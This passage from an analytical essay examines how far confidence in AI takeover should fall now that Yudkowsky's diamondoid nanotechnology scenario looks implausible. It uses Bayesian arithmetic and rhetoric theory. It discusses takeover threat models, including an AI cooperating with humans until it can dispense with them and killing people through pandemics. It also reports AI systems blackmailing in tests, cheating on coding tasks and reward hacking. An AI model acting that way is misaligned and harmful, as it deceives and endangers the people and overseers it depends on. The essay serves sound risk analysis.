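The commenter Kokotajlo gave some very powerful nanofactory a probability of about 50 percent, but a diamondoid one only 5 percent. He expects that even if diamondoid is the best material in theory, something good enough would take far less research.

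He reasoned in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An empire of superintelligences spread across a galaxy, with a million years to work, could surely build a nanofactory if one is physically possible, and titotal agreed. Human research so far has not been nearly enough. The amount needed lies somewhere in between, and since nobody knows where, Kokotajlo spreads his confidence over many orders of magnitude. For instance, he would give a 5 percent chance that ten times as much research would be enough, then 5 percent of the remaining probability to the next factor of ten, and so on. The chance that *n* factors of ten are enough is then

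1 − 0.95ⁿ

With a million times as much research (*n* = 6), this comes to about 26 percent. Getting past 50 percent takes a hundred trillion times as much (*n* = 14). Kokotajlo gave the 5 percent figure only as an example and never ran the calculation. He said he had made up his 50 percent and that, as far as he could tell, titotal was doing the same.

Titotal thought the galaxy was a misleading place to start, because it could turn one planet into a computer and cover another with laboratories. On Earth somebody has to build the laboratories first, and until then the AI has to work at the pace of the people it hires. Kokotajlo answered that the people would only do physical work under the AI's direction, and that with an obedient nation to help, an automated laboratory might take less than a year to build, or perhaps two. Titotal doubted that nobody in this nation would warn the rest of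 the world, and asked why an AI that could control people's minds well enough to prevent that would need nanotechnology.

Kokotajlo's 50 percent figure only partly supports the capability claim, because only part of it applies to the route Yudkowsky described. Kokotajlo later said he had never assumed that the AIs would invent nanotechnology before taking over, and he agreed that this was less likely than their inventing it at some point while still on Earth. If they invent it afterward, it can't be how they take over. But AIs that already command an obedient nation may be close to taking over by ordinary means, which supports the capability claim.

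The two ended by arguing about what titotal's reasoning would have predicted in 1600. Kokotajlo thought it would have led someone to declare automobiles and flying machines impossible. Titotal replied that "at least 100 years off" would have been correct, and that for every idea that changed the world, a hundred others proved too expensive or didn't work. Kokotajlo pointed out that the world economy was doubling about every 600 years in 1600 and doubles about every 20 now, so by that measure a hundred years then is like three years today. He offered this as one data point, not his main argument, and it assumes that laboratory work speeds up as fast as the economy does.

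### Weaker AIs might get there first

The commenter who gave 10,000 immortal engineers a 40 percent chance of inventing nanotechnology didn't think it mattered much whether they would succeed. The commenter expects weaker AIs to have made humans obsolete long before any AI is powerful enough to invent nanotechnology quickly. If AIs already ran most companies, laboratories and armies, they could take control without it.

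If this is right, no finding about diamond surfaces could weaken the capability claim much. But the danger it describes is very different from the one in Yudkowsky's story, where people die without ever learning that they were under attack. In this one, humans would hand over control gradually and could see at least some of it happening. Commenters on LessWrong noted that governments can change the rules during a slow takeover but not during a very fast one, although an extremely persuasive AI might stop them even in the slow case. One added that the measures that would help against the two dangers hardly overlap.

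Someone who accepts this defense can therefore stay as confident in the capability claim and still have a reason to be less confident in the catastrophe claim. If people have years to stop a takeover, it is harder to be sure that they will fail.

### What would count against the claim?

If the failure of the best-known example doesn't count against the capability argument, one can reasonably ask what would. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no observation can refute. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose critics had told it that its work would destroy the world. They compare the method of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to theology, because it relies on parables and long chains of reasoning about a being that doesn't exist yet.

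Barnett and colleagues mainly dispute the claim that AIs will end up with alien goals. Yudkowsky and Soares support it with cases of AI systems that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans do all these things. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence of its motives, since its developers trained it to act that way. Barnett and colleagues argue that, by the same logic, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, which nobody would believe without specific evidence of a plot.

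The cookie comparison is less convincing than it sounds, because we know from long experience that very few coworkers are poisoners. The complaint about past predictions is harder to answer. The essay says that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, and that whenever new evidence seemed to contradict their theory, they said the theory had been compatible with it all along.

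A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of the essay replied that arguments about the future often have to be logical rather than empirical. Some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so their absence from weaker ones proves little. This is true, but a logical argument still depends on its premises. The nanotechnology story assumes that intelligence can largely replace years of experiments, and we can already collect evidence about that.

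Others say the predictions did come true. Duncan Sabien, who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, says the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years predicting the kinds of misbehavior that AI systems now show, such as deception and hacking. Another commenter on the essay thought the institute deserved no special credit for predicting this. In a 1998 experiment, before the institute existed, researchers trained a simulated cyclist by rewarding it for riding toward a goal, but forgot to penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles and kept collecting the reward. Misbehavior of this kind fits Yudkowsky's view, but researchers who didn't share the view had already seen it, so it can't raise anyone's confidence in the view by much.

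Barnett had raised the issue earlier on LessWrong, where he said the institute had made no major confirmed predictions about AI in 20 years. Yudkowsky answers such complaints by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps leading to them, which Barnett considered a cop-out. A defender replied that the problem applies to both sides. If a dog is sitting in a burning room, people who say the fire will kill it can be proved wrong by the fire going out, so their prediction can be tested against that of anyone who expects the fire to go out. But if someone agrees that the fire will grow and thinks the dog will somehow survive, neither side's prediction can be tested against the other's yet.

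The defender has a point about the fire, but someone objected that a theory can be unfalsifiable in another way. A theory that implies the sky is green could turn out to be wrong, and so could one that implies it isn't, but no observation could contradict a theory on which the sky might or might not be green.

A claim can be hard to test simply because the decisive event hasn't happened. That doesn't make it false, but it makes very high confidence harder to justify. It is a worse problem if the people who hold the claim would keep believing it whatever they observed.

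An argument from physics could count against the capability claim, as one of its defenders explained in a comment on titotal's post. For example, someone might show that certain chemical bonds take more energy to form than a tiny machine could store, and that this rules out a large class of machines. A superintelligence would be subject to the same limit. The commenter noted that physics already rules out an AI crashing the Moon into the Earth. Titotal's argument about experiments could also count against the claim if AI systems far better than experts at theory turned out to need just as many rounds of laboratory work as experts do.

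Some ways of defending the claim that a superintelligence could overpower humanity do protect it from evidence about particular routes to takeover. Someone who answers every failed route by saying that nobody could have guessed the right one will never change their mind because a route failed. To be consistent, they can't become more confident when a route turns out to work either. But many people would have become more confident in the claim if titotal had reported that diamondoid bacteria looked feasible, and those people should be at least slightly less confident after hearing the opposite.

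## What the example was doing in the argument

When an example fails, how much confidence people should lose depends on what they were using it for. Suppose a woman tells her brother that he can easily get from Paris to Rome tomorrow, and mentions a 6 a.m. flight. He finds that the airline has cancelled it. If he already knew that plenty of planes and trains go to Rome, he still has good reason to believe her. If the flight was his only reason to believe her, he no longer knows whether he can get there, though there may well be another way. And if he has to be at a wedding in Rome by ten, and nothing else arrives in time, he will miss it.

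So the flight might illustrate something he already believed, prove that at least one way exists, or be a step his plan requires. People have used the nanotechnology scenario in all three ways, often without saying which.

### Illustrating a claim or establishing it

In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca distinguished examples, which are used to establish a rule, from illustrations, which are used to strengthen belief in a rule the audience already accepts.

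ICAR's *Example*, an entry in a French research laboratory's dictionary of argumentation, quotes their distinction and gives cases of both. In one, from Aristotle, a speaker urges the Greeks to prepare for war before the Persian king takes Egypt, because Darius and Xerxes each crossed the Aegean only after seizing it. If a historian showed that Darius crossed before seizing Egypt, the speaker would lose half the evidence. In another, a teacher explains what a migratory bird is by mentioning swallows. If the local swallows turned out to stay all winter, the teacher would need a different bird, but the class would have no reason to doubt that birds migrate.

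A failed illustration can still be a small warning that the claim may be wrong. ICAR notes that an illustration at least shows that the claim holds in the first case that comes to mind. If it doesn't hold there, it is reasonable to check a second case.

The same story can be an illustration for one listener and evidence for another, depending on what each already accepts. Someone who already thought, on general grounds, that a superintelligence could overpower humanity could treat diamondoid bacteria as an illustration, while someone who doubted this and asked how it could happen was being offered evidence. This probably explains a good deal of the disagreement over titotal's post. Many of those who thought the post changed nothing had never relied on the story, and they were replying to people who had.

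In 2013 Yudkowsky called the scenario an illustration, but in "AGI Ruin" he said the lower bounds were enough to carry the point, so he was claiming to have established something. He was also writing partly for people who did not accept the general claim, which makes the scenario an example in Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's sense.

He gave only one example, and he gave it after stating the claim. According to *Is There A Topical Dimension To The Rhetorical Example?* (2002), a conference paper on rhetoric, Aristotle advised speakers who begin with examples to give several, but said that one is enough at the end, where it acts like a witness. If the audience stops trusting that one example, however, there is no other example to support the claim.

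The paper also argues that an example can influence which features of a situation people pay attention to. This seems to be part of why Yudkowsky kept using nanotechnology. He wanted people to understand that in real life "you just fall over dead," and he worried that if he stuck to ordinary biology, they would imagine a Hollywood film in which the heroes beat the pandemic and hunt down the AI in its hidden cave.

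That is a fair concern about how people listen, but it makes the example's accuracy matter more. If the story is what persuades people that they would have no chance to fight back, they need some reason to think it is realistic. One person in the discussion asked why a scenario of certain death with low plausibility was better than one of likely death with high plausibility. *For FAI* ("friendly AI"), a LessWrong post from about 2013, had raised a similar worry. Its author allowed that nanotechnology might be the best shortcut for showing how different the future could be, but feared that it would put off physicists, whom the field hoped to attract, because they get uncomfortable when an explanation starts to sound like magic.

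### Showing how something could happen

Philosophers of science use the term "how-possibly explanation" for an account of how something could happen, whether or not it did happen that way. The idea goes back to William Dray's work in 1957. Suppose a man finds his neighbor's cat in his locked apartment and can't think how it got in. A friend gives him a how-possibly explanation by pointing out that the cat could have jumped from the next balcony to the bathroom window. If a camera had recorded the jump, the man would have a how-actually explanation. *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?* (Verreault-Julien, 2018) draws the same distinction between establishing that an explanation is possible and establishing that it is the actual one.

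*How to Explain How-Possibly* distinguishes explaining how something is possible from proving that it is possible, though the two are easy to confuse. The man already knew that a cat could get into his apartment, because he was looking at one. The friend relieved his "imaginative frustration", the state of being unable to picture how something could come about.

Many people are frustrated when they first hear that an AI could kill everyone, because they picture a program on a server, with no hands, and can't see how it could do that. Many of them want an example, and the nanotechnology story usefully gives one, with emails, mail-order proteins and a person with a beaker.

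If the bathroom window turns out to be painted shut, the man no longer has an explanation for how the cat got in, but he still knows it is in his apartment. Nobody has seen a superintelligence overpower humanity. Anyone who came to believe it was possible because they could picture it was using the story as proof as well as explanation, so when the story fails, they need another reason to believe it.

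The same difference affects Kokotajlo's comparison with 19th-century predictions of flight. People then could already see birds flying. Bacteria and algae are a similar precedent for tiny self-copying machines, but there is no equally clear precedent for an AI using such machines to replace human industry.

Calculations can help close the gap. Verreault-Julien holds that models provide evidence for claims about possible explanations, and Drexler's designs are models of this kind. But his designs start from an existing nanofactory, so they don't show how an AI could get one by email, which is what a skeptic most needs explained.

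### What remains when a lower bound fails

The capability claim needs only one working route, and a little notation shows what this means for a lower bound. Say that each route *i* would give the AI an amount of power *vᵢ*, and that overpowering humanity takes an amount *T*. The AI can choose its best route, so the power available to it is

V = max(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ)

V can't be smaller than the power that nanotechnology would give, whatever the other routes are like. If nanotechnology alone reaches *T*, so does V, and nobody has to examine the other routes. A lower bound was attractive because Yudkowsky didn't have to guess what a superintelligence would actually do, since a better option would only increase V.

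If nanotechnology falls short of *T*, *V* depends on the remaining routes and could be above or below *T*. To show that *V* is below *T*, a critic would need to set an upper limit on every route, including those nobody has thought of, and Titotal did not attempt this.

Suppose a woman says she has at least $5,000 in the bank because she has just deposited a check for that amount. If the check bounces, her balance might be $50 or $50,000. The bounced check doesn't show that she is poor, but a shopkeeper who was about to give her credit because of it should first ask for other evidence that she can pay. Yudkowsky's critics are right that his scenario no longer guarantees a minimum level of danger, and his defenders are right that nobody has shown the danger to be low. Neither point settles how confident to be that a catastrophe will happen, because that depends on the evidence for other routes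 to one.

Yudkowsky has offered a more modest minimum. He points out that algae are already self-copying, solar-powered factories about a micrometer across. A superintelligence could take them over and get them to build enough computing hardware for it to run on after humans are dead. He has said that one well-directed algae cell could rebuild a collapsed world economy.

This fallback is firmer than diamondoid in one way, because algae already exist and multiply, so the doubts about diamond surfaces don't apply. But no alga has ever built a computer, and most of the difficulty is in what "well-directed" would require. The minimum still includes a feat of engineering that nobody has performed, and it relies on the same doubtful assumption that intelligence can make up for a lack of experiments.

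### Why a pandemic would not do

The best evidence that nanotechnology was more than an illustration comes from a later dispute between Yudkowsky and titotal over the chemistry of living cells. In the surrounding discussion, someone suggested that Yudkowsky use less contentious scenarios, and pandemics came up. He replied that pandemics "aren't a locally valid substitute step" in his argument, because an AI needs its own manufacturing before it makes sense to kill the people who keep its computers turned on.

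In his story, the nanomachines kill everyone and replace the power stations, mines and chip factories that people were running. A pandemic could do only the first. An AI that released one before it could do without human workers would soon lose its electricity, so a pandemic is not an adequate substitute for nanotechnology in the story.

The story was more than an illustration, since Yudkowsky rejected another frightening scenario because it lacked a property his argument needed. Some of his critics recognize the same requirement. One argued in a LessWrong post about point 2 of "AGI Ruin" that a nuclear war would destroy the AI's hardware along with the humans, and that a super-smallpox would leave the AI with no way to act in the physical world. Another writer accepted that even governments might be able to engineer a plague, but noted that a plague wouldn't let an AI make chips unless it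 already had robotic mines and factories and could defend them.

The argument needs manufacturing that can continue without people, which doesn't necessarily require diamondoid, or even nanotechnology. Yudkowsky seems to accept more than one way to supply it. In the same discussion, a commenter proposed that an AI could kill people with a series of pandemics and then maintain itself with conventional robots, which would need only moderately better planning and control than they have now. Yudkowsky said this was false and that a moderately smart AI could not use existing robots to rebuild a collapsed economy.

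The commenter defended the idea by pointing out that most of the economy exists to feed, house, heal and entertain people, and that an AI would need only the small part that keeps its hardware running. The commenter admitted not knowing how fast that hardware wears out, how many chips there are, or how hard it is to keep a power plant going. Yudkowsky answered that he did expect a *superintelligence* to be able to rebuild with existing robots.

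That is a large concession, and it means even his own version of the argument doesn't need nanotechnology. But it also leaves the argument without anything like Drexler's calculations to check, because nobody in the exchange had worked out how many robots would be enough or how long the chips would last. The commenter also concluded that if existing machinery is enough, an AI might decide to get rid of humans long before it could build anything like Drexler's machines.

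People could also supply the missing labor. Another participant said they sometimes describe a pandemic to skeptics who reject nanotechnology but insist on a concrete story. In this version, the AI controls the only medicine and keeps a small group of people alive to maintain its hardware and begin building a replacement, while everyone else dies. Fewer than ten people had heard it, but they seemed to find it more convincing and less like science fiction. The participant thought it was better not to rest the main example on one side of a fierce argument about future technology. Other suggestions included an AI that persuades people to build self-sustaining data centers, or waits until they do, and one that recruits human collaborators.

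In most of these stories, people build what the AI needs. The critic of point 2 found this reassuring, arguing that an AI's best plan would be to cooperate with humans because they are much better at acting in the physical world and are willing to work for money or a cause. Someone replied that a hostile AI would cooperate too, while checking at every step whether it could manage without them. So the need for human labor explains why an AI might behave well for a while, but gives no assurance that it will continue to.

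The requirement also holds only if the AI wants to keep running. An AI that didn't care about its own survival would have no use for factories, and a pandemic or a nuclear war would be enough. The critic regarded this as the worst case, but noted that some people might survive and that the AI wouldn't be around to check. If nobody survived, the result would be extinction without takeover, and it wouldn't have required nanotechnology.

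### Which conclusions need it

Two readers of titotal's post disagreed about whether nanotechnology matters. One had the impression that it is essential to the story in which an AI kills all humans without warning or signs of preparation. The other replied that Yudkowsky frequently says his argument doesn't depend on it, and thought this was obviously true.

The two readers can both be right, because they have different conclusions in mind. The first is talking about how humanity would die, and the second about whether AI is dangerous.

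| Conclusion | What the AI needs | Dependence on nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction, with no chance to resist | A way to kill everyone, and its own manufacturing, both prepared quickly and in secret | Heavy, while industry still needs people |
| Slower takeover through human industry | Robots, power plants and chip factories that people build for their own reasons | Slight |
| Gradual loss of control | A growing share of the decisions in companies, governments and armies | None |

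The reader who thought nanotechnology mattered argued that an AI could grow without relying on global supply chains if it could build a self-copying nanofactory without a long series of slow, expensive steps in the real world. If it couldn't, a sudden takeover would be unlikely. On this view, nanofactories must be quick to develop as well as possible, because a design that took 20 years of laboratory work would be no use to an AI that had to act before anyone noticed.

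This makes titotal's findings more relevant than they first appear. The sudden takeover scenario depends on nanofactories taking very little trial and error to build. Broken tips and months of failed attempts don't rule out nanofactories, but they are evidence about how much trial and error the work takes.

Another fast and hidden method could replace diamondoid, and Yudkowsky suggests repurposed algae. Few other routes are both fast and hidden. Robots and data centers, for example, are large, and someone has to pay for them.

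A slower takeover avoids this problem because nobody has to hide anything. People would openly build the robots and automated factories because they are profitable, and a hostile AI would only have to wait. Once the factories could run without people, an AI that controlled them could release a pandemic without warning, and its victims would experience much the same attack as in the original story. So nanotechnology mostly affects how early the danger begins, since without it an AI probably has to wait for humans to automate their own economy.

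Waiting carries risks for the AI. The critic of point 2 argued that by the time it was ready, other AIs would exist and some would actively defend humans. One reply pointed out that this depends on someone having built an AI that really wants to defend humans, and that having many AIs does not guarantee that any of them will. Another reply accepted that a sudden takeover was unlikely for now but did not find this very reassuring, since humans could spend a while without power before they died, though it agreed that they would have more time to act.

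Gradual loss of control doesn't involve the example at all, because people would hand over the power themselves.

Yudkowsky can therefore consistently say that his case for catastrophe doesn't need nanotechnology. He can't say this as easily about his prediction that everyone will fall over dead in the same second, at least if he expects that to happen while humans still run the factories. Someone who accepted that prediction but now doubts that any fast and secret form of manufacturing exists should expect a slower and more visible danger instead.

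## How large the change in confidence should be

Someone who can say how confident they are in the nanotechnology example and in the other routes to an AI takeover can calculate how much the example's failure should change their confidence in a takeover, even though nobody can calculate the likelihood of one from first principles. The probabilities below are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

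### Many routes

Let *a* be a person's credence that the showcase example works, meaning that a superintelligence really could overpower humanity that way. Let *q* be their credence that at least one other route works if the example doesn't. The capability claim is true if the example works, or if it fails and something else works, so their credence in the claim should be

a + (1 − a)q

If they learn for certain that the example fails, they are left with *q*. Their credence has fallen by

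a + (1 − a)q − q = a(1 − q)

When the routes are independent, this is the probability that the example would have been the *only* one to work.

Suppose someone gives the example a 50 percent chance and each of four other routes an independent 30 percent chance. The chance that all four other routes fail is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so *q* is about 0.76. Their initial confidence in catastrophe is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.88. Once they learn that the example fails, their confidence should fall by 12 percentage points, to 0.76.

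His sister agrees with him about the example but thinks there are so many other routes that *q* is 0.999. Her confidence falls from 0.9995 to 0.999, a change of 0.0005, which is too small to notice. The two of them could accept everything titotal wrote about chemistry and still change their confidence by very different amounts.

The fall is zero only if *a* is 0 or *q* is 1, so anyone who gave the example some chance and isn't certain that another route would work has to lose some confidence. This supports the commenter who argued that if ten failed examples should lower confidence, one should lower it too. Suppose someone is 56.4 percent confident that MacGyver can sink the ship and gives each of his ten best methods an independent 5 percent chance. Ruling out one method lowers their confidence to 54.1 percent. Ruling out all ten lowers it to 27.2 percent, which comes from methods nobody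 has described. The first failure lowers confidence by 2.3 points and the tenth by 3.6, because each method matters more when fewer are left.

If the reader who stayed at 56.4 percent was reporting their confidence that MacGyver *can* sink the ship, *q* can't be higher than 0.564, because adding the boilers can only raise the total. Since their confidence fell by less than 0.1 points, their credence in the boiler method can have dropped by no more than about 0.23 points. So either the reader had never given the boilers much of a chance, or Bob's long reply hardly persuaded them.

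However, the reader's figure was for the ship actually sinking, which also depends on whether MacGyver wants to sink it and whether anyone stops him. If nearly all the reader's doubt is about those two things, *q* could be 0.999 and the 56.4 percent would barely change. The reader's position therefore makes sense only for someone who is almost certain, rather than fairly confident, that MacGyver would find a way.

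Listing routes to catastrophe does not show that *q* is very high, even if the list is complete. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) is meant to answer people who respond to warnings about AI by asking "But how?". It sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five pathways, according to whether the deaths were unintended or were intended by a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself. The list has no gaps, because any such event was either intended by someone or not, and humanity has to prevent all five to survive. But this establishes only that blocking one pathway is not enough, which would be true even if each of the other four had a one-in-a-million chance.

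### How narrowly to describe the example

Someone who gives some kind of nanotechnology a 50 percent chance might give only 5 percent to the diamondoid bacteria Yudkowsky described. With *a* at 0.05 and *q* at 0.76, the fall is 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.012, or about 1 point instead of 12. If the other kinds of nanotechnology count among the remaining routes, *q* is higher and the fall is smaller, from 88 percent to 87.4 percent.

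This could become an excuse for never changing one's mind, since almost any failed example looks unimportant when described in enough detail. To avoid that, the change in confidence should depend on how much the evidence covers. Titotal's findings about germanium tips and carbon dimers apply to diamondoid and perhaps a few similar materials, but the argument that experiments would take years applies to nanofactories in general. Someone who accepts that argument should lower their credence in the whole category, however they describe the example.

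The evidence may also weaken the example without ruling it out. If the man who gave nanotechnology 50 percent now gives it 10 percent, his credence in the capability claim becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.76 = 0.784. It has fallen by almost 10 points, compared with 12 if he had ruled nanotechnology out.

### A failure that counts against every route

In these examples, the failure of one route gives no information about the others, but that may not be true in reality. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) break the path to catastrophe into stages and examine what could stop it at each one. They don't assume that the pathways are independent. They point out that blocking one pathway can lower the risk from that pathway, but conclusions about the overall risk require examining the alternatives and the weaknesses they share.

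Different takeover scenarios can also share obstacles, since slow experiments could delay a new virus or a robot army as well as nanomachines. One way to account for this is to treat the failure of one scenario as evidence about the capability claim itself and apply Bayes' rule.

Suppose a woman starts with a credence of 0.7 that a superintelligence could overpower humanity. She thinks that if it could, there was a 50 percent chance that the best-known example would look implausible on close inspection. If it couldn't, she thinks the chance was 80 percent. (She doesn't say 100 percent, because a bad example might survive inspection.) After reading titotal's post, her credence should be

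0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.35 / 0.59 ≈ 0.59

So her confidence should fall by about 11 percentage points. Her friend also starts at 0.7 but thinks any human's guess about a superintelligence's methods was very likely to be wrong, so he puts the two chances at 78 and 80 percent. His confidence falls by half a point, to 0.695. His view is close to Kokotajlo's.

The friends disagree only about how likely the example was to fail *if the capability claim is true*. Defending a small change in confidence requires arguing that this probability was high. Pointing out that other routes exist isn't enough. A high probability of failure is harder to argue for when the author presented the example as a minimum.

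The calculation with many routes is a special case of this one. The man who started at 0.88 implicitly gave the example a 43 percent chance of failing if the capability claim is true and a 100 percent chance if it is false. The two falls in confidence are different ways of counting the same evidence, so adding them together would count it twice.

### Gains and losses have to balance

If proof that diamondoid bacteria were feasible would have made someone more confident in the capability claim, that person must become somewhat less confident now that the bacteria look implausible. Yudkowsky himself explained why in his 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

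Write C for the capability claim, F for the example failing inspection and S for its surviving. One of the two must happen, so

P(C) = P(C | F) × P(F) + P(C | S) × P(S)

A person's credence before the inspection is therefore a weighted average of the two credences they might have afterward. If one of these is above the average, the other has to be below it. Subtracting P(C) from both sides and rearranging gives the exact relationship:

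[P(C) − P(C | F)] × P(F) = [P(C | S) − P(C)] × P(S)

The possible loss of confidence multiplied by its probability equals the possible gain multiplied by its probability. The woman whose confidence fell from 0.70 to 0.59 when the example failed would have risen to 0.85 if it had survived. She thought the example had a 59 percent chance of failing and a 41 percent chance of surviving, so both products are about 0.063.

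Yudkowsky's main illustration is the trial of accused witches, as the priest Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld described it in 1631. A bad life was taken as proof of a woman's guilt, but so was a good one, because witches were said to try to seem virtuous. Fear and calm in prison both counted as signs of guilt. Spee heard many confessions and so saw every version of this reasoning, whereas someone who followed a single trial would have seen only one.

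The same standard applies to individual steps in the nanotechnology story. If AlphaFold's success at predicting how proteins fold should raise confidence in the story, then broken microscope tips and months without a clear image of the diamond surface should lower it.

The balance also explains why surprise matters. Suppose someone starts with 70 percent confidence in AI catastrophe, gives the example a 5 percent chance of surviving inspection, and would go up to 90 percent if it did. When it fails, they should lose only about 1 point. Suppose another person starts at 70 percent but is 90 percent sure the example will hold up, so its survival would take them only to 73. When it fails, they should drop to 43.

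People who say the example was always a long shot are therefore right to change their minds only slightly, if they really thought so at the time. That is hard to check afterward. Yudkowsky notes that scientists write down their predictions in advance for this kind of reason, but few readers of "AGI Ruin" are likely to have recorded how plausible they found diamondoid bacteria.

*Updating on Bad Arguments*, a LessWrong post from 2024, applies the rule to arguments in general. Its author is 10 percent confident that the last common ancestor of octopuses and cuttlefish was intelligent. A sensible friend, Richard, believes it was and might have a good argument. When his argument turns out to be irrelevant, the author should lower that confidence below 10 percent.

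A commenter objected that the order of learning matters. If the author was at 10 percent before learning that Richard disagreed, the disagreement should first have raised the figure, and the bad argument might only bring it back to 10. The author accepted this, but thought that someone who already knew that smart people held the view should still end up below 10. Some people probably first heard of Yudkowsky's scenario from titotal's post, so they learned at the same time that intelligent people fear an AI takeover and that those people's favorite example is a poor one. Together, the two facts could raise or lower these readers' confidence.

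### From capability to catastrophe

Confidence in the catastrophe claim usually changes less than confidence in the capability claim, because catastrophe depends on more than capability. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 30 percent chance if the capability claim is true and a 10 percent chance if it is false. The 10 percent covers disasters in which no superintelligence overpowers anyone, which many people also worry about. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise treat accidents and deliberate misuse as risks in addition to the takeover scenarios they study. Strictly, the catastrophe claim requires the capability claim, so without these other disasters the second figure would be zero.

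With a credence of 0.7 in the capability claim, the chance of catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.24. If that credence falls to 0.59, the chance of catastrophe becomes 0.3 × 0.59 + 0.1 × 0.41, or about 0.22. An 11-point drop in confidence in the capability claim therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 2 points. Under the strict definition, the chance of catastrophe falls from 0.21 to about 0.18.

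The loss shrinks because the two conditional chances, 30 and 10 percent, are only 20 points apart. The gap is much larger for someone who thinks that a superintelligence able to overpower humanity almost certainly would do so. If that person puts the first chance at 95 percent instead of 30, the chance of catastrophe falls from about 70 percent to 60. So doubts about capability should lower the estimates of people who are most pessimistic about AI goals and human responses the most.

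The failure might also change the 30 percent, because a slower and more visible takeover would give people more time to stop it. If this lowers the chance of catastrophe, given the capability claim, from 30 percent to 25, and confidence in the capability claim falls too, the total drops to 19 percent. The extra time accounts for 3 of the 5 points lost, more than the doubt about whether a superintelligence could win. People who argue only about whether another route exists overlook this effect.

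A drop from 24 to 19 percent may not affect what anyone should do. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to avoid the risk. They conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety, so someone who accepted their reasoning before the drop has no reason to abandon it afterward.

### Best examples and vivid examples

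A maths teacher writes a university reference for James, who wants to study mathematics. The teacher mentions only that James is punctual and tries to look smart. These are good qualities, but the reader will probably think less of James, because the teacher must know whether he is good at maths and would surely have mentioned it if he were.

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, explain this effect, known as faint praise, as an inference from missing evidence. They had set out the mathematics in an earlier conference paper, *Damned by Faint Praise* (2009). Write *h* for the claim that James is good at maths and *n* for the teacher not mentioning the subject. The silence counts against James when

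P(n | h) < P(n | not h)

They tested this on 95 students at Cardiff University, who rated whether James deserved a place. The faint praise lowered his rating when it came from the maths teacher, but the same words had no reliable effect from a tutor who met James once a term and might not know about his maths. When the teacher had already described James as clever and quick to learn, adding that he was punctual raised his rating.

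If someone arguing that AI could take over knows which routes would work and wants to be convincing, she will describe the best one. When that route fails, her listeners also learn something about the routes she passed over, since she thought they were worse. They would have learned much less about the others if she had picked a route at random.

Suppose an advocate knows of five routes, and that two of them work if the capability claim is true and none work if it is false. A listener is 70 percent confident in the claim, then learns for certain that the route the advocate described doesn't work. If the advocate chose that route at random, the chance of choosing one that doesn't work was 0.6 if the claim is true and 1 if it is false, so the listener's confidence should fall to 0.42 / 0.72, or about 58 percent. Other ways of choosing the route give very different results.

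| How the advocate chooses | Chance that her example fails if the claim is true | Listener's credence after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a route that works, four times out of five | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Picks at random | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Picks the most vivid route, which is usually impractical | 0.9 | 0.68 |

People do seem to reason this way. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021), 723 participants judged whether five hidden sticks were longer or shorter than 5 inches on average. A contestant who could see all the sticks showed them one, and won a reward if the participant answered "longer" (or "shorter", for other participants). When the contestant wanted "longer", a stick only slightly longer than 5 inches should have been weak evidence for that answer. But two-thirds of the participants had said beforehand that they expected contestants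 to show their strongest stick, and this group leaned towards "shorter" instead, with an average rating of about 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The remaining third, who didn't expect this, stayed at 50.

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in a 2019 post on Econlib that when a brilliant person defends a view with mediocre arguments, listeners should become less inclined to believe it. One commenter objected that people almost never make the best case they can for what they believe, and that much of what they post has more to do with social status. If so, a bad argument is closer to a random pick from the arguments for a view than to the best of them.

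The failure of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example should probably count about as much as the failure of a random example, or somewhat less, and far less than the top row of the table implies. He chose the example partly for its strength and partly for its vividness. He also couldn't test which routes would work, so on this subject he was more like James's tutor than James's maths teacher.

Extreme examples are also less informative because they vary more than typical ones. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) models a speaker who knows many true anecdotes but can share only one. If she wants the listener to go even slightly further than he would choose to, she tends to pick an extreme anecdote, though she very probably knows one that would give him an almost exact picture of the situation. The listener can correct for her bias, but he still learns less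 because of the extra variation. By the same reasoning, a spectacular takeover story is a poor guide to ordinary routes whether or not it turns out to be feasible.

Secrecy may also explain why nobody has published a better example. Sienicki and Sienicki, for instance, deliberately leave out anything that could serve as instructions for causing harm. In the notation for James's reference, such secrecy raises P(n | h), the chance of silence when there is something to tell, which weakens the inference from silence. But secrecy can't explain why Yudkowsky chose a bad example from those he was willing to publish.

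### When an argument may be flawed

Titotal's investigation is an argument too, and it could be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide a formula for taking this into account. They were thinking of reports on whether particle accelerators could destroy the Earth, for instance by creating a black hole. If a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance *if its argument is sound*. Writing X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, the overall chance is

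P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

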